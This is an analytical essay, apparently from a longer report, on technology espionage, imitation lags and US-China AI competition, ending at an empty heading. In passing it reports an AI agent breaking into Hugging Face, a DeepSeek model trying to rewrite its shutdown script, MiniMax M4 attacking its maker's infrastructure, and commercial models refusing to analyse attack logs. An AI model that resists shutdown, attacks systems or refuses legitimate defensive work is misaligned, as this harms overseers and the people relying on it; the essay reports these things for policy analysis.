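East Germany relied increasingly on espionage as Western governments tightened export controls on advanced technology. The Stasi's foreign intelligence service kept a database of the scientific and technical material its informants sent home. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses that database to estimate how much the country gained from spying.

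The database that Glitz and Meyersson describe in their 2017 working paper lists 189,725 items from 2,968 informants. Half the informants sent four items or fewer, while the busiest, who worked at the East German embassy in Washington, sent 5,344. The economists used the Stasi's keywords to match 151,627 items to 16 industries. About two-thirds of those items concerned computers and electronics.

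They then estimated each industry's total factor productivity, which is the output it gets from a given amount of labour and capital. If A_W is West German productivity and A_E is East German productivity, their main equation is, in simplified form:

change in ln(A_W / A_E) over three years = ρ × (items received in the previous three years / East German output) + controls

The estimate controls for patenting in both countries, the initial productivity gap, and lasting differences between industries. The coefficient on the inflow, ρ, was −0.049 with output measured in millions of euros. An increase of one standard deviation in the inflow, or 1.4 items per million euros of output, therefore reduced the ratio of West to East German productivity by about 7%.

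The Stasi might have placed spies in industries where the productivity gap with West Germany was about to change anyway. To check, Glitz and Meyersson first used only variation from informants already active in 1970, whom the Stasi could not easily move to other industries. They then used the departure of productive informants, many of whom had probably retired or changed jobs. Both methods gave larger estimated effects. Stasi reports also had no clear relationship with the productivity gaps between West Germany and 18 other countries, which makes it less likely that the East German result was a coincidence.

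The published article estimates that without espionage the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. That is more than twice the effect in the working paper, so the exact size is uncertain. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the return from espionage at roughly 10 billion euros a year. Even so, West German productivity was almost three times East Germany's in 1989.

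The productivity gap between West and East Germany grew in computers and electronics, the Stasi's main target. By the working paper's estimates, West German productivity in that industry was 4.8 times East Germany's in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989, and the ratio would have reached 6.6 without espionage.

Espionage also displaced domestic research. A one-standard-deviation increase in stolen information reduced later East German patent applications by about 0.16 per million euros of output, or half the average rate. In the working paper's simulation, this lost research cancelled about a quarter of the productivity gain. In remarks quoted by OODA Loop, Meyersson called espionage "a way to keep up" and said it was not a strategy for world leadership.

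The historian Kristie Macrakis judged East Germany's industrial espionage programme a failure because secrecy clashed with the openness that science needs. In 1986 the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and informants delivered several items in 1988, but East Germany still could not produce such chips in large numbers. Glitz and Meyersson call the programme as a whole a success. Both judgments could be right if espionage helped most industries but could not make up for weak chip factories.

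Theft may also narrow a gap by weakening the leader. In *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, Kao and Tadepalli (2026) studied 164 publicly known incidents involving American companies. China was the beneficiary in 80% of them. Within five years of a successful theft, the victim's revenue and research spending were both about 40% lower. Failed attempts had no such effect. Kao and Tadepalli found no evidence that China gained a larger share of world exports in the affected industries, although they consider their industry-level results less certain. An AI company might suffer less if a foreign state used its model in secret and took none of its customers.

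### Why fighters became harder to copy

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli 2019) makes the best-known argument that copying has become less useful. It argues that an imitator needs access to the knowledge itself and the absorptive capacity to use what it has taken, meaning laboratories, factories, skilled workers and past experience. Both have become harder to get as weapons have grown more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and has about 300,000 today.

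Much of the knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people gain it through experience and cannot fully write it down. It is spread across large organisations. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35 fighter, so a defector could take only a small part of what they knew. The United States struggled to reproduce its own technology when it needed more Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads. It had kept few records, and most of the experts had left. Making the material again took ten years and cost over $90 million.

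Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts to catch up. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all others obsolete. Germany matched it within three to five years, although it had little access to British know-how. China had far more help with its J-20 stealth fighter. Chinese hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also obtained the wreck of an American F-117 and recruited engineers from Western companies.

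China's J-20 fighter entered service in 2017, twelve years after the American F-22. Each took about twenty years to develop, and Gilli and Gilli conclude that copying saved China little time or money. That may understate the benefit, because China had previously designed only much simpler aircraft and might have needed thirty years without foreign help.

Engines were the hardest part of a fighter for China to copy. China spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015, yet the J-20 entered service with an older, weaker engine than its designers had intended. On an earlier fighter that China copied from Russia, the Chinese engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours at one stage, compared with 400 hours for the Russian engines.

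### The replies, and what has happened since

Robert Farley, a specialist in military technology, largely agrees with Gilli and Gilli but thinks they neglect the law. In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), he argues that governments impose export controls because technical difficulty alone does not stop technology from spreading. Some of China's delay may therefore come from controls and patents rather than complexity. He also says that Gilli and Gilli give too little attention to the arms trade, through which countries obtain advanced weapons legally.

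The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) stresses how little error a fighter allows. Even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is too high for an aircraft with one engine. *Correspondence* (2019) contains a formal reply by Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh and a response from Gilli and Gilli.

China has since started to narrow the gap with foreign military engines, according to Narayanan (2024), writing for the defence publisher Janes. In January 2026 the J-20's manufacturer released pictures that appear to show the fighter flying with the WS-15, the engine its designers had wanted (Army Recognition, *China's J-20A stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines*, 2026). *The J-20 Stealth Fighter Spent Years Flying On Borrowed Engines* (19FortyFive, 2026) reports that the engine is entering service and may be more powerful than the F-22's, but has yet to prove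 reliable. China has also been flying two newer, tailless designs since December 2024, and the Pentagon expects they could enter service by 2035 (FlightGlobal).

China's lack of tacit knowledge delayed it for a long time but did not stop it. The delay still mattered, because the F-22 had been in service for about twenty years when the J-20 got its intended engine.

### Which case a trained model resembles

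Gilli and Gilli expected AI to be hard to exploit militarily because a country would have to fit it into complex weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz compares AI with electricity or the internal combustion engine. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, he expects AI's general usefulness to limit the advantage of being first in most applications. Both views treat AI as one technology, but whether it meets Gilli and Gilli's two conditions for imitation depends on which part of it a country is trying to copy.

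Model weights are easier to copy than any of the historical examples. Soviet engineers who had a complete B-29 still had to make every part of their copy, whereas a copied weights file is already a finished model and needs only suitable chips and software to run. Small faults also matter less in a model than in a jet engine, because a model that fails once in a thousand tasks is still useful for most work.

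Chips and the factories that make them are much more like the engine. They depend on extreme precision, specialised machines and long experience, and China has spent heavily on them without catching up. The Soviet Union had a similar difficulty with submarine propellers. Its spies obtained information on how the Americans made them, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them the same way.

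Research skill lies between the two. An important method may fit in a few lines, but choosing which methods to try and rescuing a failing training run take experience. Chinese developers already have much of that experience, and Glitz and Meyersson found that espionage helped most where East Germany was already close to the West. In the quarter of cases with the smallest gaps, one extra item of intelligence per million euros of output cut the West-to-East productivity ratio by about 32%. In the quarter with the largest gaps, the estimate was 3%, too small to distinguish from zero. If that pattern holds, stolen AI methods would be worth more to China than stolen chip designs, because China is further behind in chips.

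The comparison with AI could fail in several ways. A model may come to depend so heavily on its maker's own chips, software and tools that its weights perform much worse without them. A thief also learns less from copying weights than from copying an aircraft, because copying weights doesn't require learning how to make any parts. The comparison is most doubtful for models that can do AI research. If a model has the skill of an experienced researcher, a thief who copies its weights also gets know-how that no engineer could have written down.

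### One theft or a steady flow

A single theft was most useful when the target technology changed little. An atomic bomb of the 1945 design was still a formidable weapon in 1949, and an outdated bomber could deliver it. Computer technology kept improving, and East Germany fell further behind even though the Stasi collected material for two decades.

The departure of informants gives the most direct evidence of what happens when stolen information stops arriving. Where the Stasi lost productive sources, it received less information, and East German productivity then worsened relative to West Germany's. The estimated effect of each piece of information was more than twice as large with this method as in the main calculation. Glitz and Meyersson warn that this estimate may be too high, since West Germany might have caught more spies in industries that were about to advance.

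Of the material it assessed, the Stasi rated only 2.8% as "very valuable", and that 2.8% accounted for most of the measured benefit. A steady flow of material may therefore help partly because it gives a spy agency more chances to get something important.

The earlier arithmetic of theft left out the loss of domestic research. If reliance on theft slowed the follower in the original example from 70% to 60% of the leader's speed, then a year after a single theft it would be six months behind instead of five. With a new theft every six months, the gap at the lower speed would never exceed 4.4 months, so the follower might hardly notice the damage to its own research until the thefts stopped.

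## Why the follower's users may get a capability first

Copying a model or method can help a developer reach a capability sooner, but nobody outside the company benefits until it lets them use the result. Before release, developers test the model, add safeguards, find chips to run it on and choose their customers, and governments sometimes intervene. If these steps take the leader much longer than the follower, people in the trailing country can get a capability first, even though their developers reached it later.

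### Counting from release

The capability lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it. The usable lag is the same delay, counted between the dates on which each side's users can use that level:

usable lag = capability lag + follower's release delay − leader's release delay

Suppose an American company reaches a new level of capability in January but releases nothing that good until October, nine months later. A Chinese company reaches the same level in August, seven months after the American one, and releases its model in September. The usable lag is 7 + 1 − 9 = −1 month, so the Chinese company's users get the capability a month before the American company's users.

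| Capability lag (months) | Follower's release delay | Leader's release delay | Usable lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 7 | 1 | 9 | −1 |
| 7 | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | −1 |

The follower's users get a capability first only if the leader's delay in deploying it is longer than the capability lag plus the follower's own delay. If the capability lag is four months, a six-month delay by the leader is enough, provided the follower deploys within less than two months of developing the capability.

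Most published estimates of the Chinese lag measure the time between public releases, so they are closer to usable lags than to capability lags. In hacking, the dates allow a rough comparison of the two. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, and Anthropic launched the newer Mythos 5 in June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, in late October, eight months after Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview. Moonshot's users would have gotten this ability first only if Anthropic had kept all its Mythos models from customers until November.

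### What delayed American models in 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but gave it only to selected partners. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the company had reported that the model, working alone, found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. The partners got the model about six weeks after Anthropic's staff did and could look for such flaws in their own systems before attackers had similar tools. Other companies had to wait more than three months for Anthropic's next models, so the lag in usable capability depends on which users one counts.

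Another delay began on June 12, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to those next models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency had raised concerns about jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't quickly separate its foreign users from its American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

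Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick during the negotiations, according to Fortune (2026). Lutnick lifted the order on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*). The company began restoring access the next day.

Eighteen days add little to a usable lag of several months, but the order may affect customers' choices for much longer. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual claim. A foreign bank that builds on an American model now has to plan for losing it overnight, while nobody can switch off a Chinese model that the bank has downloaded. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a hedge, though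 they warn that this hedge carries more political risk than people commonly assume.

In November Anthropic held models back by its own choice. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. They were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models need, in words quoted by Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. (Anthropic also postponed some training, which affects the capability lag instead.)

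Companies also keep some models for their own research. The public learned of one at OpenAI only because an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others, in July. OpenAI's investigation, published in August, traced the break-in mainly to IM1, a research model that only its own staff could use. A developer has commercial reasons to keep such a model to itself. Serving it to customers would take up chips that could run experiments, and would let rivals distil the model by training their own on its outputs.

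This delay is the hardest to measure because a company doesn't have to disclose that the model exists. OpenAI's researchers can use a model like IM1 while its customers wait for it. A country could therefore lose its lead in what the public can use even as its laboratories pull further ahead.

### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and opened it to users on July 16, 2026. Within days, demand had outgrown the company's supply of chips and it stopped accepting new subscriptions, according to *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). Moonshot published the weights on July 27 (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*).

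The chip shortage helps explain why giving Kimi K3 away made business sense for Moonshot. It could not serve everyone who wanted the model, but other companies could run it on their own chips, and each one that did made Moonshot better known. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) adds that DeepSeek's fame had shown Chinese start-ups how an open release attracts investors and staff. American developers with plenty of paying customers have less to gain from giving models away. Krywko quotes Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, who warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". OpenAI sells access to closed models, so it has an interest in the question.

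Publishing the weights didn't make Kimi K3 immediately usable for everyone. The file takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to the software developer Willison (2026), so just loading it would fill the memory of 20 H100 chips. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips, which would cost over $2 million at an illustrative $35,000 per chip, including its share of a server. A cloud company can afford that, but a small hospital would have to wait until somebody offered the model as a service or made a smaller version.

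A high price can delay use as much as a late release can, because people can't use a model they can't afford. AISI estimates that a run on its simulated network cost about half as much with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as with Claude Opus, and far less still with DeepSeek V4. Kimi K3, however, has not been cheap to run.

Lighter testing also saved Moonshot time. On July 23 the British and American testing institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3, finding that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot published the weights four days later as planned. Anthropic responded to inadequate filters in November by stopping releases. The comparison is a little unfair to Moonshot, since Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than the best American models and therefore less dangerous to release. The Chinese government doesn't seem to have delayed the release either. In ChinaTalk's *China's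 Mythos Moment*, one writer observed that officials did not appear to check new models for hacking or biological capabilities.

### Why Chinese releases may slow down

Some Chinese developers have begun keeping their best models closed to make money from them, according to ChinaTalk. A closed model can still reach users on launch day through a website or an API, which lets other companies' software send it requests. But the developer can serve only as many users as its chips can handle, and Moonshot's experience in July shows that this capacity can run out quickly.

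Chinese law has also required reviews since 2023, mainly of public chatbots. A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment and must register its algorithm with the authorities. These rules don't cover research or internal company use, so they delay a consumer app more than a factory's own system.

Beijing has been considering stricter rules for the strongest models. In early July, officials discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, as The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported. Ten days later, Xi Jinping gave a speech in which he called for openness but also demanded "security and controllability". Webster reads the speech as a sign that the government had not yet decided how to balance openness with control. He thinks a threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests could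 lead to a ban on open weights, but he doubts that fear of dissidents will, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely.

On October 16, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls could restrict the export of models with 2 trillion or more parameters (learned numbers), or with certain world-leading capabilities. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed the parameter threshold (Chan, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, 2026). The draft exempts technology that is already open, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), so it would not affect Kimi K3's published weights.

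Access through an API is exempt too, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Foreign users could keep using Chinese models online, but for a developer short of chips, serving them online is a poor substitute for letting other companies run the model. So far the government has not used the draft to stop releases. Within a week, an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

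In July, ChinaTalk's writers predicted what Beijing would do with a Chinese model as good at hacking as Mythos. They considered three outcomes: an ordinary open release, early access for ministries and trusted companies, and a secret model for the state. Three writers put the chance of an open release at 20%, 35% and 45%, and the chance of early access for trusted users at 65%, 45% and 45%, respectively. A fourth, Irene Zhang, thought a secret model was the most likely outcome, at 45%, partly because China has a long history of secret strategic projects.

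The argument against an open release was that its benefits, such as foreign goodwill, would be spread thinly, while a security service would have to share hacking tools it wants to keep to itself. Officials might also keep testing indefinitely, because none of them would want the blame for approving a dangerous model. In ChinaTalk's phased-release scenario, ordinary Chinese companies wait months for access while other laboratories build similar models. If the follower's delay were five months, the usable lag in the first example would rise from −1 month to 3 months.

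So far, events have been closest to the outcome that most of the writers thought less likely. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. But other Chinese developers have since become more careful. On December 3, DeepSeek published a policy that requires one approval to offer a model online and another to release its weights. DeepSeek will compare each model with the strongest existing open-weight model and the leading closed ones, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

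A week before DeepSeek published the policy, the safety organisation Concordia AI reported a test that shows why the two approvals differ. A DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 12% of runs with the provider's filters on and in 40% without them. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without those filters.

MiniMax went further with its new M4 model. It removed some capabilities from the public version and will offer them only to selected Chinese research institutions, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times on December 8. In MiniMax's own tests, M4 had broken modern encryption schemes and attacked the company's infrastructure. Chinese developers seem to be running into the same problem that delayed Anthropic some months earlier, and at least two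 are responding similarly.

### A model of who waits

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine when withholding an AI system makes society safer. The model has three groups. Capable attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal a similar system, distil one, buy access through intermediaries or wait for a foreign release. Defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain much of the world's software, have fewer ways to get such a system. Casual attackers use only what is easy to obtain.

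Each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ per year, so the chance that a member still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Releasing the system helps only those who would still be without one. Commey chose the rates for the first two groups as illustrations, and treats casual attackers as having almost no other source:

| Group | λ | Average wait | Chance of having no substitute after a year |
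|---|---|---|---|
| Capable attackers | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 39% |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% |
| Casual attackers | about 0 | very long | nearly 100% |

At these rates, a release helps defenders more than capable attackers, because the attackers are more likely to have found an alternative already. Withholding gives capable attackers better access than defenders whenever the attackers' λ is higher. But in the table, casual attackers gain the most from a release, which is the main argument against it.

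Commey then compares four policies by adding up their benefits and subtracting both the harm and a one-off loss because nobody can recall published weights. The harm grows with the attackers' advantage over the defenders and with casual misuse. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of cases, a private period for selected defenders followed by release in 31.3%, permanent controlled access in 18.3%, and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. Some form of withholding was therefore best in about half the cases.

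These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Permanent control was best in 32.3% of cases when Commey widened the ranges and in 7.7% when Commey narrowed them. The amount of casual misuse mattered more than the speed of capable attackers. Permanent control was best in 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and in 38.2% in the highest.

A private period protects people only if the defenders finish their repairs before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at rate μ and the period lasts τ years, the chance of this is:

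μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here λ is the rate for capable attackers. Commey's illustrative μ is 2.5, so defenders need just under five months on average. With a six-month private period and the attackers' rate from the table, the chance of success is 60%. If attackers instead got an equivalent Chinese model after four months on average, λ would be 3 and the chance would fall to 43%. Even an unlimited private period would raise it only to 45%.

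This calculation shows how a short Chinese lag reduces the value of waiting, but Chinese open models also weaken Commey's assumption that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. When Moonshot publishes a model, both can download it on the same day. If such models are the main substitute, withholding an American model gives capable attackers little head start over defenders, because both groups are waiting for the same Chinese release.

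If a Chinese intelligence service already had a model as good as one Anthropic was withholding, Anthropic's restraint would not hinder the service but would deprive American defenders of a useful tool. Withholding the model would then make sense only if it prevented enough casual misuse, or a large enough permanent loss, to outweigh the harm to those defenders.

Safeguards can have the same effect as withholding, as Hugging Face found after the break-in. Its staff wanted to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the team finished the work by running GLM-5.2, a Chinese model months behind the American frontier, on its own machines. This was a single incident, and nobody has measured how often such refusals happen.

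### The case for withholding

Commey's result supports release least when casual attackers could do serious damage. A state can find another model, but a teenager or a small-time extortionist might not, and publishing the weights gives them one permanently. A company that sells access online can close accounts and improve its filters. The best open models currently need expensive hardware, which limits casual use, but people can rent chips by the hour and developers keep making smaller versions.

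Withholding a model can also slow the follower's developers. They can't train on its answers until they have access to it, so a longer release delay by the leader may lengthen the capability lag. In the original example, the usable lag was −1 month when the leader waited nine months. If the lack of American outputs made the follower take nine months instead of seven to reach the same level, the usable lag would be 9 + 1 − 9 = 1 month, and the leader's users would still be first. Nobody has measured this effect, but because of it, treating the three delays as independent overstates what the leader loses by waiting.

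Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger depends on what safeguards developers build and whether they will hold a model back when something looks wrong. Amodei also thinks a leading company can pressure its rivals to follow its example. The argument is more believable because Anthropic gives up sales when it delays a release, although Anthropic also markets itself to customers and recruits as the careful company. Recent steps by DeepSeek and MiniMax are consistent with good practice spreading, but both companies also face pressure from Beijing and have found dangerous abilities in their own models.

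How long a company can wait depends on the size of its lead. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably need an agreement between the two countries. That argument is about developing much more powerful systems. A company with a lead of four to eight months can much more easily wait two or three months to repair software or improve filters, and American users would still be ahead even if Chinese developers released their models immediately.

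## How widely each country puts AI to work

Releasing a model early helps a country only if people use it. They also need the model to be good enough for the task, enough chips to run it, and organisations able to act on the results. A hospital with access to an excellent model may gain nothing from it because its records are on paper or its doctors aren't allowed to rely on the answers. Many tasks don't need the best model, so a country can trail at the frontier and still get more work out of AI than the leader does.

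### The arithmetic of deployment

Suppose a follower has one-sixth of the leader's chips. Its model costs a quarter as much to run per task, so each chip completes four times as many tasks. The follower uses 70% of its chips to serve users, while the leader uses 40% and keeps the rest for research and training. The follower then completes about 1.17 times as many tasks as the leader:

1/6 × 4 × 70/40 ≈ 1.17

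These numbers are invented, but a fourfold difference in cost is realistic. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, compares prices from January 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although both scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' index. Price is only a rough guide to chip time because a company can sell at a loss. A cheaper model also loses some of its advantage if it needs more tokens per task.

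The calculation also assumes that both models do the task equally well. If they don't, the result must be multiplied by the ratio of their success rates. With these numbers, the follower stays ahead as long as its model succeeds at least 86% as often as the leader's. JPMorganChase argues that in most real applications a model 90% as capable but much cheaper will beat a frontier model that fewer users can afford. That holds in this example if "90% as capable" means succeeding 90% as often.

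Small differences in reliability compound over long tasks. Suppose a programming job has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it. If the trailing country's model gets each step right 97% of the time, it finishes 0.97⁵⁰, or 22%, of such jobs. With 99% reliability per step, the leading country's model finishes 61%.

| Task | Follower's success rate | Leader's success rate | Follower's completed tasks, relative to the leader's |
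|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting customers' emails | 95% | 98% | 1.13 |
| A 50-step programming job | 22% | 61% | 0.42 |
| A problem beyond the follower's model | 0% | 40% | 0 |

The 0.42 figure is too favorable to the follower if failed jobs are hard to tell from finished ones, because someone then has to find and fix the mistakes.

Serving so many users also leaves the follower less compute for research and training. In the example, the follower has 30% of its small stock left for that work, while the leader has 60% of a stock six times larger, a 12-fold advantage. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, the earlier formula shows the follower's lag lengthening from about nine months to twelve.

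More computing capacity doesn't help a country whose organisations have too few tasks for AI. If a country has enough chips for a billion tasks a day, but its offices and factories have found uses for only 300 million, it completes 300 million.

### Ding's argument about diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has made the best-known case that using a technology matters more than inventing it. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which keep improving and have uses in almost every industry. Ding argues that a great power gains much more from spreading such a technology through its whole economy, which takes decades, than from dominating the new industry that makes it.

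In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals and had many of the best scientists, but the United States became the leading industrial power. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts across American industry. American colleges trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers who could use the new methods. A century later, Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected its economy to overtake theirs. It never did, which Ding explains partly by the wider use of computers in American business.

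People often cite this argument in support of China's strategy. JPMorganChase cites Ding in noting that wide adoption has sometimes mattered at least as much as discovery. But Ding's own research suggests that China has been bad at spreading new technology. In a 2023 article on China's "diffusion deficit", Ding found that China ranked far higher in its capacity to innovate than in its capacity to spread innovations. Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt cloud computing and industrial software. Ding also counted 159 universities in the United States with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 29 in China. Similarly, the Soviet Union's excellent science spread poorly through its economy.

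One objection is that these measures predate the boom in chatbots. AI can spread through phones people already own, as mobile payments did very quickly in China. This addresses only part of Ding's case, because the theory concerns productivity in firms, and personal uses such as asking a chatbot for a recipe do little to raise it. A stronger objection is that AI may supply some of the missing skill. If a model can write a factory's software and explain how to install it, a shortage of trained engineers may limit adoption less than it did with machine tools.

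The historical evidence is also thin. Ding relies mainly on three industrial revolutions, and the United States had other advantages in the second, including a huge home market and plentiful resources. American factories also took roughly forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, which gave followers time to adapt. But if AI comes to speed up its own development, better models could arrive faster than any country's firms can absorb the old ones.

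The argument that diffusion matters is convincing if AI keeps improving at a pace firms can match. China was bad at diffusion as of 2023, but it may have improved since.

### AI Plus

The State Council launched the AI Plus programme in August 2025. It targets more than 70% adoption of "intelligent terminals", AI agents and similar products by 2027, more than 90% by 2030, and an "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. The programme covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. It doesn't specify what the percentages are of. If a new phone with a built-in assistant counts, China can reach 70% largely by replacing old phones.

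According to Luong, Beijing and local governments encourage adoption by subsidising online access to models and licences for trained models, partly because Chinese customers are reluctant to pay for software. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' power bills by up to half. The government also treats data as a factor of production, like land or labour, and lets companies record it as an asset in their accounts. China now has more than 120,000 "high-quality" datasets, according to the official count in *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (王, 2026).

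Local governments have also been eager users. Within weeks of DeepSeek's R1 release in January 2025, Shenzhen's Futian district introduced 70 "AI employees" based on the company's models to handle documents and residents' requests. Local officials' careers depend partly on carrying out Beijing's priorities, which gives them good reason to announce such projects, so an announcement is poor evidence that staff use the system.

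Over 30% of China's larger manufacturers use AI, according to the chief engineer of the country's industry ministry, quoted in Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026). "Larger" means yearly revenue of at least 20 million yuan, or almost $3 million. The ministry also counts more than 56,000 basic smart factories, 9,000 advanced ones, 500 excellent ones and 15 at the top level. If no factory appears in two groups, about 85% of these factories are at the basic level, so adoption is wide but mostly shallow. The engineer's success stories, such as cameras that find tiny defects six times as efficiently as human inspectors, presumably come from factories at the higher levels.

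China clearly leads the United States in industrial robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new ones in Chinese factories in 2024, more than in all other countries combined, and about 34,000 in American factories. China also has far more factory workers, so the difference per worker is smaller. In 2023 it had 470 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, compared with 295 in the United States. Most of these machines repeat programmed movements, such as welding the same seam, and do not need language models to work.

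Robots that depend on newer AI are at an earlier stage. Chan told Congress that Unitree, a Chinese company, made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The carmakers Xiaomi and NIO are trying out humanoids on their assembly lines, and some local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots by hand to produce training data. But Chan considers Tesla and Google's Waymo the world leaders in self-driving cars, and ranks American developers among the best at the models that control robots. China's advantage is mainly in making the machines cheaply and in large numbers.

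Luong thinks this advantage could grow by itself. Cheap open models make it easier to put AI into factories, the factories produce data that isn't available online, and developers use it to build better industrial models. American export controls would do little to stop this, because they target the chips used to train frontier models. The idea is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect. It may be small, because factory owners have little reason to share production data with competitors, and records of one machine's faults may be useless for another machine.

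### Counting users

More than 700 million people in China were using generative AI by the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). The figure comes from the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body, and 王 says it is an estimate. CNNIC puts adoption at over 50%, which must be a share of the whole population, including children and old people.

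Microsoft instead uses anonymous data from its own software to estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts the United States at 31.3%, in 21st place. China isn't among the top 25, so its share was at most 30.2%. By the second quarter the American figure had risen to 33.0%, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

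The two methods give very different results for China. THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reports Microsoft's estimate that 15.4% of working-age people in China used AI in the first half of 2025, compared with 26.3% in the United States. China has almost a billion people of working age, so that would mean about 150 million users, while CNNIC counted 515 million in June 2025.

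Microsoft probably misses a lot of Chinese use. Its data come from more than a billion Windows computers, with adjustments for other devices, but many Chinese people use chatbots mainly on their phones. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) says that Microsoft's coverage of parts of China is limited. CNNIC's number may be too high if it includes people who tried a chatbot only once.

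Microsoft's figures also look low for the United States. A survey by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming found that 54.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2025. CNNIC put the share at 36.5% of China's population that June. The age groups differ, which exaggerates the gap, but both kinds of evidence put the United States ahead in mid-2025. By CNNIC's count, China has since added nearly 200 million users and may have caught up.

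Most Chinese AI users seem to want answers to everyday questions. In CNNIC's survey, 76% used AI for such questions, 48% for pictures or video, and 38% for working with text, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026). But use is becoming more practical, and 王 reports that people used AI assistants and office tools more than twice as often as a year earlier.

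### Businesses and productivity

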